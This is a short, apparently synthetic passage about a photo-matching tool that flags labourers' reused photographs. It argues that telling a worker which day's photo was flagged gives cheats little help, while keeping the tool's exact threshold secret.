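Telling a labourer which day's photograph was flagged would give cheats little help, because anyone who reused a picture on purpose already knows which one it was. Officials might still worry that explaining flags would teach cheats how to avoid them, which is a good reason to keep the photo-matching tool's exact threshold secret.
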